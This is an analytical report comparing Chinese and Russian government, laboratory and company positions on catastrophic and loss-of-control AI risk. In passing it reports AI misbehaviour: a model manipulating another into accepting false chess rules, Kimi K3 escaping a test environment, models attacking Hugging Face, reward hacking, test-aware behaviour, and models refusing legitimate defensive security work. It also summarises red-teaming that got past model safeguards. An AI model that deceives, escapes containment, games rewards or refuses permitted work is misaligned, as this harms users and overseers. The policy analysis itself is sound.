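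They don't conclude that companies should stop releasing open models. In the same paragraph, they criticise closed models for having safety rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to check. The objection is reasonable, and it also suits China's interests because Chinese companies specialise in open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government may eventually regulate open models in tiers.

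References to human survival also became more prominent. After the second edition came out, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reported. According to Sheehan and Singer, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing said the framework had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". The third edition's first principle lists risks to human survival and development after risks to the public's legal rights, the public interest and national security.

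The same principles describe innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI policy, and the drafters focus mostly on more ordinary dangers. The third edition covers hallucinations, stolen passwords, home robots that injure people, illegal information that threatens the official ideology, and people who see only opinions they already hold. TC260 even classes foreign export controls as an "inherent safety risk" of AI because they can cut off chip supplies. "Security risk" would be a better translation, since the drafters are objecting to US policy. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 risks in the second edition and could not tell how the party would rank them.

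### Documents that give catastrophe less weight

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, did rank the risks in a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025, two months after the framework's second edition. Concordia AI reports that CAICT ranked them by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. Harms that are severe, likely and already occurring come first. Leaks of personal data from chatbots get a medium priority because they are common but less serious. Self-aware AGI that escapes control gets a "medium-low" priority despite the extreme harm it could do, partly because the technology for it is immature. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

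The result depends on how the criteria are combined. If priority were probability multiplied by harm, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people would count as 80 million expected deaths, far more than any data leak could cause. CAICT seems to rate each criterion separately, so an enormous harm can count for little more than a large one. It also marks down future dangers twice, because they are unlikely soon and because the technology is immature. A government using this method would tend to postpone work on loss of control until the technology was nearly ready, which may be too late if the work takes years. But a government with few skilled inspectors has good reason to start with problems it can already study.

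The political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated the first half of the report in his newsletter ChinAI. His notes do not cover the ranking, so the source for it is Concordia's account, but they confirm that CAICT knows the technical arguments. The report lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks of fast-improving models and cites German research on how users get around safeguards. It also describes a chess match in which DeepSeek's model persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, then won with illegal moves. CAICT's partners in writing the report included the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

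Other details suggest that CAICT is not focused on catastrophic risk. Concordia was surprised that the report did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, since CAICT's president had spoken publicly of its importance. CAICT observes that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Ding adds that CAICT's safety benchmark covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity when it started in April 2024, but that the update a year later reported only on hallucinations.

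CAICT and TC260 may not disagree, because TC260 lists loss of control without claiming that it is likely. The CAICT report also came out eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so CAICT may now think the danger is closer. But the report shows that a Chinese official body can know the arguments for catastrophic risk and still put data leaks ahead of it. In terms of the three claims, this is a mild rejection, more about timing than about whether the danger is real.

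Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI required a system of emergency response. Later that year, AI Safety in China covered an emergency-response standard for AI. The standard barely mentions frontier risks, though it was an obvious place to plan for a model that escapes or helps someone make a virus.

The white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025 has more authority than anything by TC260 or CAICT because it came from the State Council, China's cabinet. It calls the dangers of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses "increasingly prominent". Concordia thinks this is the first document directly from the central government to emphasise that risk. The sections on biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks don't mention any danger from AI, although a pandemic started with the help of AI could kill far more people than a chemical attack.

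The omission may reflect a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently helped to host with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia suggests that the government wanted to advertise its role. TC260 had written about AI and biological weapons only two months earlier, so the regulator's specialists knew of the risk, but its omission from the white paper suggests that the risk had not yet become a standard part of government policy.

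Officials' public comments on the framework's third edition also gave little hint of its more alarming passages. In a state television report carried by CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre called for better tests for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source software. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies praised regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies have room to make mistakes and correct them. The report presented the framework as routine regulation of a useful technology, and nobody in it mentioned human survival or AI that improves itself.

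### China's AI safety institute

Chinese safety specialists also have their own organisation, CnAISDA, which Yao, Xue and Zeng help to lead. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to AI Safety in China (2025). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese AI experts built it on their own initiative, whereas the British government initiated Britain's institute.

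The association is a network of existing institutions. Its well-known leaders give it scientific prestige and make it a natural partner for foreign researchers who want to compare methods or discuss an incident. It also gives people who fear losing control of AI a recognised place in Chinese policy, which they might not have if officials saw the subject as Western propaganda.

CnAISDA is much weaker as a testing body than the British institute. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and depended on its members' goodwill for any tests. The British institute employs its own specialists and studies Chinese models as well as Western ones. In August 2026 its researchers found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, could get out of their test environment. The United States also has a government centre for testing AI. The difference between CnAISDA and the British institute is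 mainly one of money, staff and access, because neither body can forbid a company to release a model. In China, that power belongs to the CAC.

CnAISDA may also be losing its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. The new organisation opened in Shanghai in July 2026, and TC260 names it in the third edition's principle on international cooperation. With 29 member states, it can do things that a network of scientists can't. But its members joined largely for access to technology and training, so it may pay less attention to loss of control than Yao and Zeng would like.

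### What the law requires

China's binding rules emphasize different risks from the framework. Sheehan and Singer find that the main motive for these rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. Consumer protection has since become more important, and a 2026 rule bans AI companions for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

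| Measure | Status | Main purpose | Provisions on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of public-facing models | Binding | Control of forbidden content | No required tests for help with biological or chemical weapons |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Binding | Preventing deception | None |
| Ban on AI companions for minors | Binding | Protecting children | None |
| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding | General basis for later AI rules | No detailed duties |
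| Export controls of autumn 2026 | Binding | Control over foreign access to Chinese technology | Might reduce some misuse abroad |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Safe use of agents | "Operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Agreement on risks and remedies | Loss of control and weapons misuse |
| National standard on agent safety | In drafting, to be mandatory | Safe design of agents | Not yet known |
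| General AI law | No official draft | Undecided | Some experts want a power to suspend dangerous work |

Almost none of China's binding AI regulation is therefore directly about catastrophe, but some of it could still help. The CAC already makes companies submit models for testing before release, so it could add a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons without building a new system. The American federal government would find that harder. OhmyNews notes that the United States has no uniform federal rules for AI either, and that state laws and companies' voluntary policies fill the gap.

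The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of these measures. Its new clause gives AI governance a basis in national legislation but creates no detailed obligations for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A later regulation could build on the clause to restrict dangerous research or tighten censorship.

The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, and the legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Legal scholars have been writing their own drafts. The one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create an AI regulator, give the makers of large general-purpose models special duties, and require licences for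 high-risk work.

Zhou Hui, who led that draft, wants to go further. He proposes a legal "safety valve" that would follow a general AI law and give the State Council a temporary power of suspension under strict conditions. This would be a much more serious step than another statement of principle, because the government could stop a Chinese company from developing a valuable model. But Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now. His proposal is good evidence that such ideas can appear in a Chinese academic journal, but not that the government will adopt them.

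The export controls of autumn 2026 are less clearly a sacrifice made out of concern about AI risk than they first appear. They grew out of closed-door talks that the Ministry of Commerce began in June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options then ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China (2026) reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. The controls were in place by the end of October, and AI Safety in China wrote that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

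Their purpose appears mainly strategic. The ministry in charge deals with trade, and the talks covered chips and closed models as well as open ones, as we would expect if Beijing wanted to protect valuable technology and gain leverage over Washington. Keeping a powerful model in China might prevent a foreign terrorist from using it, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese terrorist or make the model easier to shut down. A government worried mainly about loss of control would restrict what companies may build or run, wherever the users live.

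In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over what it does on its own. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the world's first.

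The standard could still focus mostly on stolen data and unauthorised payments. A Chinese report on agent security that AI Safety in China summarised in 2026 concentrates on such near-term problems, though it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If the standard requires developers to show that an agent will not resist shutdown, China will have a binding rule aimed directly at loss of control. The rule would only be evidence that officials considered the danger worth including. It would be stronger evidence of their concern if the CAC held back a profitable Chinese product for failing the shutdown test.

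## What Chinese companies and laboratories do about the risks

Chinese researchers publish far more on the safety of frontier AI than they did in 2023, but the companies building the country's most capable models have been slower to act. Some promised safety plans but never published them, and outside testers keep finding weak safeguards. A few companies have nevertheless taken safety steps that put them at some disadvantage. In August 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) held a model back for two weeks because it was so good at hacking.

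### Safety research

Concordia AI has the best count of Chinese safety papers. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, up from six a month over the seven months before that. By mid-2026 Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a two-week visit that July. The host, Nathan Labenz, estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred a month, so China might be level with them or well behind. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though Labenz says he paid for the trip himself.

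For the 2024 report, Concordia counted a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and it dealt with large models or with AI for scientific research. It left out work on smaller models, autonomous weapons and protecting models from theft, so its total is fairly conservative. But a paper's topic is weak evidence of what its authors fear. Some of the increase may reflect the general growth of Chinese AI research, and some of the work serves several purposes. One benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory checks both whether a model is harmless and whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony.

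Concordia identified 11 leading research groups in 2024. It counted a group if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers. Most of the groups were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. The exceptions included ByteDance's Responsible AI team and the Asian research arm of Microsoft, an American company. Labenz found the same reliance on universities two years later. China has no equivalent of the small American nonprofits in which a rich donor pays a few people to pursue an unpopular idea for years, so Chinese safety researchers are mostly professors with ordinary academic careers.

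Alignment was the most popular subject in Chinese AI safety research in 2024. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was among the weakest, partly because Concordia excluded work on small models, which much of the Chinese research used. Researchers at Tianjin University were already testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". By 2026 work on interpretability had grown, and Chinese researchers had written about deception, AI systems that copy themselves, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. The third edition of TC260's framework describes much the same behaviour, which its drafters could have learned about from Chinese laboratories as well as from foreign reports.

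The people who do this work clearly know the Western arguments. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, speakers said they hoped to match centres in Berkeley and London, and they credited METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute on their slides. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on the American AI safety debate. Yet when Labenz asked a professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, the professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that. A researcher can study deceptive models for years without expecting them to end humanity, so 60 papers a month are strong evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers are ignorant of the risks, but not evidence that they are widely alarmed.

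### Promises

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks. Two years later Z.ai had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek either. The omission is especially awkward for Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines.

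In December 2024, an industry alliance under CAICT released a domestic version of the Seoul pledge, signed by 17 companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA and with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Its absence is hard to interpret. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, so one that cared only about its reputation would probably have signed again. DeepSeek may have lost interest in the subject or been reluctant to repeat a promise it did not expect to keep.

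Labenz's best guess is that the frameworks are missing because companies and officials treat setting standards as the government's job, and a company that published its own might appear to overstep. That is plausible, since companies deal with the CAC every week and sometimes every day. But the law does not yet require tests for weapons misuse, so companies that wait for the government have no obligation to run them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe this deference as a strategy of "complete passivity" toward highly advanced AI.

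In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks, which they then used to test Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered strategic deception and AI that conducts research on its own, both of which Chinese testers had mostly neglected. The laboratory used software from the British institute for its tests. So a Chinese developer can publish such a framework without getting into trouble, but the laboratory is state-backed, and a private company might feel less free to do the same.

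Leading Western companies have published frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. It says some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A published framework still lets outsiders see when a company changes its commitments, which they cannot do with Z.ai or DeepSeek.

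### Delays and restrictions

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a Chinese company making a sacrifice for safety. The company postponed releasing the model's weights to test and strengthen the safeguards, and meanwhile let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws and came just behind them at exploiting flaws. Z.ai also said that its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

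Two weeks is a meaningful delay in a market where Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new systems within a few weeks of one another in early 2026. The pause also gave software makers some time to repair flaws before criminals could download the model. But Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, still meant to release it, and admitted that it could not then control how people altered or used it. The announcement was also good publicity for the model's abilities, and the Trump administration was considering rules for open models, which gave Z.ai another reason to look careful. Because the delay was short and may have done much for Z.ai's reputation, even a company indifferent to the risks might have waited.

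Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a much stricter precedent. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences, and later developed a less capable version for the public. Anthropic could do this because it never releases its models' weights. To do the same, Z.ai would have to stop releasing the weights of at least its best models.

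Moonshot acted later than Z.ai. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. Moonshot released the weights anyway. By late October it had introduced curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These curbs might lose Moonshot some legitimate customers, since security testers ask for the same help as criminals. They would not affect copies of K3 already downloaded.

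ByteDance had set up a new safety department by October. The department costs money, but delaying a product over safety would be stronger evidence of concern. The October newsletter covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing its task. Western researchers study this as an early form of misalignment. But customers don't want agents that cheat either, so DeepSeek would have good reason to fix the problem even if it didn't fear losing control of AI. Alibaba discloses more than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with safety work in both the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team.

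The government caused the longest delay. Labenz says Chinese companies had models comparable to ChatGPT in 2023, but the government kept them from launching for about six months while officials wrote standards. Those standards served mainly to control content, and catastrophic risk was not the reason for the delay. The episode still counts against the claim that China would never slow down, because it shows that Beijing can hold back its AI industry when it wants to.

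### Tests of Chinese models

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the broadest Chinese comparison of models. Its first report covered models from 15 developers worldwide and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, Concordia combined a model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards into a risk index. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Concordia used dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its capabilities or intentions.

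The results varied between companies in the same country. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's became riskier and then improved on the three kinds of misuse. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's models, while loss-of-control risk rose most sharply for those of xAI, an American company. In the first quarter of 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched a new version of the platform, which covered 47 models and added manipulation as a fifth danger. An update in August reported that the indices had risen severalfold. The change of version could explain some of that increase, but the direction matches the earlier reports.

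Chinese models' capability is now clearly ahead of their safety, which puts them below Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line, and Labenz found that people in the Chinese field hardly dispute this. FAR.AI, the American organisation behind the scientists' dialogues, reaches a similar ranking by trying to get around models' safeguards with prompts. The safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to get around, those on Google's and xAI's are easier, and those on Chinese models are easier still. Concordia works with Chinese laboratories and would gain little from embarrassing them, so its agreement with foreign testers is good evidence that the gap exists.

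Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with other models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows that K3 could attack small, poorly protected systems on its own once someone had given it access.

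The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers. The American models were much more dangerous without safeguards, but with safeguards on, K3 was the one that would help a user attack something. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how developers manage risk, found an even sharper contrast between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology that could serve medicine or weapons, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

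CAICT agrees with the foreigners about part of the problem. Concordia AI reported that CAICT tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. CAICT then invited Chinese companies to register for a new round in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Because companies can choose not to register, the results may leave out the developers with the weakest safeguards.

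Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, makes the most hostile assessment. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Remler (2026) examines seven Chinese developers and concludes that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. He says that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He also wants governments to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, which is sensible because criminals can do harm without the world's best model.

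But the dangers Remler counts include censorship, industrial dominance and other countries' dependence on Chinese technology, so a model could do badly in his assessment without making a catastrophe more likely. He also claims that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense", and as support he picks out social order and supply chains from the second edition of TC260's framework. That edition also covers loss of control.

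### How the companies compare with Western ones

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, used that evidence to grade the companies against fixed standards. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the six categories.

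| Company | Country | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
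| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Labenz argues that much of the difference between American and Chinese companies would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out. These scores only partly support him. The three Chinese companies average 0.74, and the five American ones, counting Google DeepMind, average 1.78. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the American average to 1.33, but more than half of the gap remains. Most of the remaining gap comes from Google DeepMind, since Meta and xAI average only 0.99. China has no company as careful as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but its companies are not unusually careless compared with Meta and xAI.

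All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, their weakest area. They do relatively well on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta. This fits what Chinese regulators ask of them. Companies put their effort into preventing the ordinary harms that the CAC checks, and much less into testing for dangerous abilities, which it doesn't require. No company does well on existential safety, and the reviewers found even the best attempts "entirely inadequate".

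The index depends mostly on public documents, so a company that works on safety but says nothing about it gets a poor grade. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute tried to compensate by giving the panel a description of Chinese regulation. The institute also has its own agenda, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a ban on developing superintelligence. The evidence stops two months before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and the delay might have improved the company's grade a little.

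### The dispute over open weights

Critics see the free release of powerful models as the clearest sign that Chinese companies don't care about misuse. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that attackers adapt faster than defenders because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complains more narrowly that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models as capable as one that a competitor had just tested for safety, but did not present comparable evaluations. The companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders would have to take their word for it.

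The companies have strong commercial reasons to release their models with open weights, even though doing so makes the cost of training hard to recover. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts that cost at about $200 million for a frontier model. Webster explains that open release brings young companies the attention they need to attract investors and staff. American export controls also leave them short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Open weights let others supply the computers. Open release can also bring attention quickly, as when Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its launch, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

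Alibaba's behaviour supports the commercial explanation. It has its own cloud business and plenty of computers. Earlier in 2026 it kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, but with Qwen 3.8 it went back to releasing the weights and asked other companies that run the model for a share of their revenue. If Alibaba had closed the earlier model for fear of misuse, it would hardly have opened a newer one a few months later.

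Supporters of open models also point to their protective uses. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, its staff asked American models for help, but the models refused because of their safeguards. The staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more, which Papadatos considers overstated. The case shows that a model that refuses every such request can hinder defenders, but one successful defence doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

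Western companies such as Mistral also release open weights, and people in China compare their own practice with Meta's earlier release of its Llama models. Closed models are not secure either. FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can fix those weaknesses, but Moonshot can't fix a copy of K3 on someone else's computer.

Some American critics have money at stake. Every three to five months, leading American AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models, according to a source quoted by Axios and cited in Lawfare. Free Chinese models undercut what these companies sell, so they would want restrictions whether or not the models were dangerous. Other objections have little to do with catastrophe. Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*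 that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. That may reassure an American company worried about its data reaching China, but it doesn't address the risk of criminals running the models on their own servers.

American safety researchers and Chinese regulators have a more substantial disagreement about what to regulate. The researchers ask what the most malicious user could do with a model. Chinese rules apply to the services companies offer the public, partly because the best models are so large that hardly anyone can run them at home. Webster estimates that the hardware to run one at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. The argument from size is good for teenagers and people in psychological distress, but weak for hostile states and well-funded gangs, which could afford the hardware.

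Labenz thinks that Chinese officials and researchers also trust that they can undo a model's release within China. They can press cloud providers to remove it, and he finds it plausible that they could track down an unregistered operator from its electricity use. No other government can do this, so even if China managed to remove a model at home, it would remain available everywhere else. He considers this a blind spot, especially for biological weapons, because an epidemic that began abroad could still reach China. If he is right, officials can take misuse seriously and still approve releases that make it more likely, so their approval of open-weight releases is poor evidence that they are indifferent to the risk.

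### What founders and engineers say

Chinese founders seldom talk about the danger of AGI in public, and the engineers who speak to visitors mostly complain about other things. When the journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, almost every researcher they met said that their company lacked the advanced chips to train and run its models. Lawfare quotes their account as evidence that American export controls work. The account also suggests that people in these companies think more about chips than about catastrophic risk, since an engineer who can't get enough chips to finish the next model is unlikely to spend much time on what happens if it becomes too powerful. However, the journalists were not surveying views on catastrophic risk, and engineers at a company that is behind would complain about chips whatever they thought of the danger.

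Z.ai's conduct and its answers to the Future of Life Institute are the most direct evidence of a company's position on extreme risks. Z.ai does some safety research, has procedures for responding to incidents, and otherwise leaves these risks to the government. Gao Wen, who runs a state laboratory, put development first more openly than any company has.

Several Chinese experts told Webster why they are calm. If AI systems start to escape human control, they said, it will probably happen to the Americans first, and officials in Beijing would then have time to block a release or demand new safeguards. People in Silicon Valley generally think the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Relying on this delay is sensible for a company or government that expects to stay behind, even if it believes the danger is real. But the delay helps only if American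 companies disclose what goes wrong, and if the problem appears before a Chinese company has released the weights of a model that could also escape control.

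## Russian leaders, state documents and researchers

Russia has no frontier AI developer, so its officials, scientists and companies have had less reason than China's to take a public position on catastrophic risk. Vladimir Putin often speaks about AI and has linked technology to the destruction of humanity, but he usually treats AI as a tool that foreigners or criminals could use against Russia. A few Russian experts explain the case for fearing that humans will lose control of AI as fully as Western researchers do, but the engineers who build Russia's models rarely discuss it in public.

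### Ruling the world

Putin made his best-known remark about AI on 1 September 2017, when he told students that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". He was speaking at an open lesson for the start of the school year, which more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. In his opening remarks, recorded in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he called competition between countries strong and even fierce, and said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

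That phrase went into the headline of AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017) and has been associated with him ever since. People who quote it usually leave out his statement just before it that AI brings "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", his view that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable", and his promise that Russia would share its knowledge. In full, the remark is less of a call to race. However, monopoly was the only threat he described, so the remark does not show that he was thinking of machines escaping human control or of mass death.

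Putin's most consistent worry about AI has been monopoly. In November 2023, AP reported, he called foreign dominance of AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible" and complained that models trained on Western data reflect Western ethics that Russia objects to.

On 26 November 2026, Vladimir Putin withdrew his prediction that the country leading in AI would rule the world. Speaking at AI Journey, a yearly conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, he recalled making the prediction almost ten years earlier and said the situation had since changed radically (Interfax, 2026). He said that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development, and that the important thing was how well people and autonomous systems worked together. He also expected AI to become a public good that nobody could monopolise, according to TASS's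 *IN BRIEF*.

A leader who expected some country to build a superintelligence soon would be unlikely to say this, because ownership of that system could then decide everything. This suggests that Putin does not share that expectation, which drives much of the American debate about China. The revision may also be an attempt to make the best of a weak position. In the same speech, he complained that the most advanced models cost more and more and need giant computing centres, doubted that they would pay off in the long run, and warned of the risk to banks that lend to such projects, as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported. *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), on the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, also makes this argument, calling the change both a sober diagnosis and a forced manoeuvre by a country that cannot outbid the American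 cloud companies.

The claim about racing therefore has to be put differently for Russia. Putin wants Russia to be "at the forefront" of AI and to spread it through the whole economy, but he describes a competition to use AI widely without depending on anyone else for it. Such a policy can still be reckless if the government puts unreliable systems in charge of power stations or weapons, but it is much less likely to produce the first system that nobody can shut down.

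### A tool in human hands

Putin has compared AI with nuclear technology more than once. In 2020 he acknowledged that AI carried dangers and said that everything depended on how carefully people used it, as with nuclear energy, according to a printed extract from the transcript. He repeated the comparison in 2024 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of Russian and foreign experts. He weighed the value of nuclear technology in medicine, farming and transport against the threat from nuclear weapons, according to the transcript that E-wave Tokyo (2024) published in Japanese.

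Zhang Ya-Qin used the nuclear comparison to ask whether humanity would have been better off without the technology. Putin did not raise that question, and described AI as a priority because Russia was short of workers, with unemployment at 2.4%. The comparison also leaves out the danger that most frightens researchers who worry about loss of control, which is that an AI system, unlike a reactor melting down, could have goals and resist the people who try to switch it off.

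Putin still described AI as a tool in November 2026. He said that as AI becomes more autonomous and agents appear, it could become an even more powerful *orudie* (орудие, "tool" or "instrument") in human hands, for creation or for harm. RIA Novosti (2026) quoted him accurately but used *oruzhie* (оружие, "weapon"), which differs by one letter, in the headline. In English, Sputnik also used "weapon", while TASS used "instrument". Readers who see only "weapon" will think Putin was warning mainly about arms, but his point was more general and included them. In both versions people do the harm, so he was talking about misuse.

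The table lists the main risks he named in the speech, as reported by TASS, Sputnik and RIA Novosti Crimea (2026), which quotes the Russian more fully.

| Risk | What Putin said | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign dependence | Someone abroad could press a "button" and everything would stop working | Russian models, data centres and nuclear power to run them |
| Foreign values | Models trained on them subtly shape the thinking of millions | Russian requirements for how models behave, and more Russian training data |
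| Cyberattacks | Specialists call October 2026 a "black October" | Protection for the state, infrastructure, businesses and citizens, without excessive bans |
| Human error and malice | AI with unrestricted access to data and systems multiplies both | Protection against attacks, and limits on what agents may do |
| Unapproved use at work | Staff may leak personal data and trade secrets to foreign models | Reorganising work around AI, since bans will not stop them |
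| Mistakes by agents | Few precedents exist, and the law has not caught up | Human control over certain steps, and liability insurance |

The first two rows concern Russia's independence. A foreign government could do serious damage by cutting off software that hospitals and power companies depend on, and Putin said that Russia had already been through something similar. But the way to end that dependence is to build more AI at home, so this fear gives him a reason to speed up. Cyberattacks are the closest to a catastrophic risk in the table, since a successful attack on the electricity grid could kill many people. Chen Yixin, China's security minister, had published much the same list two months earlier.

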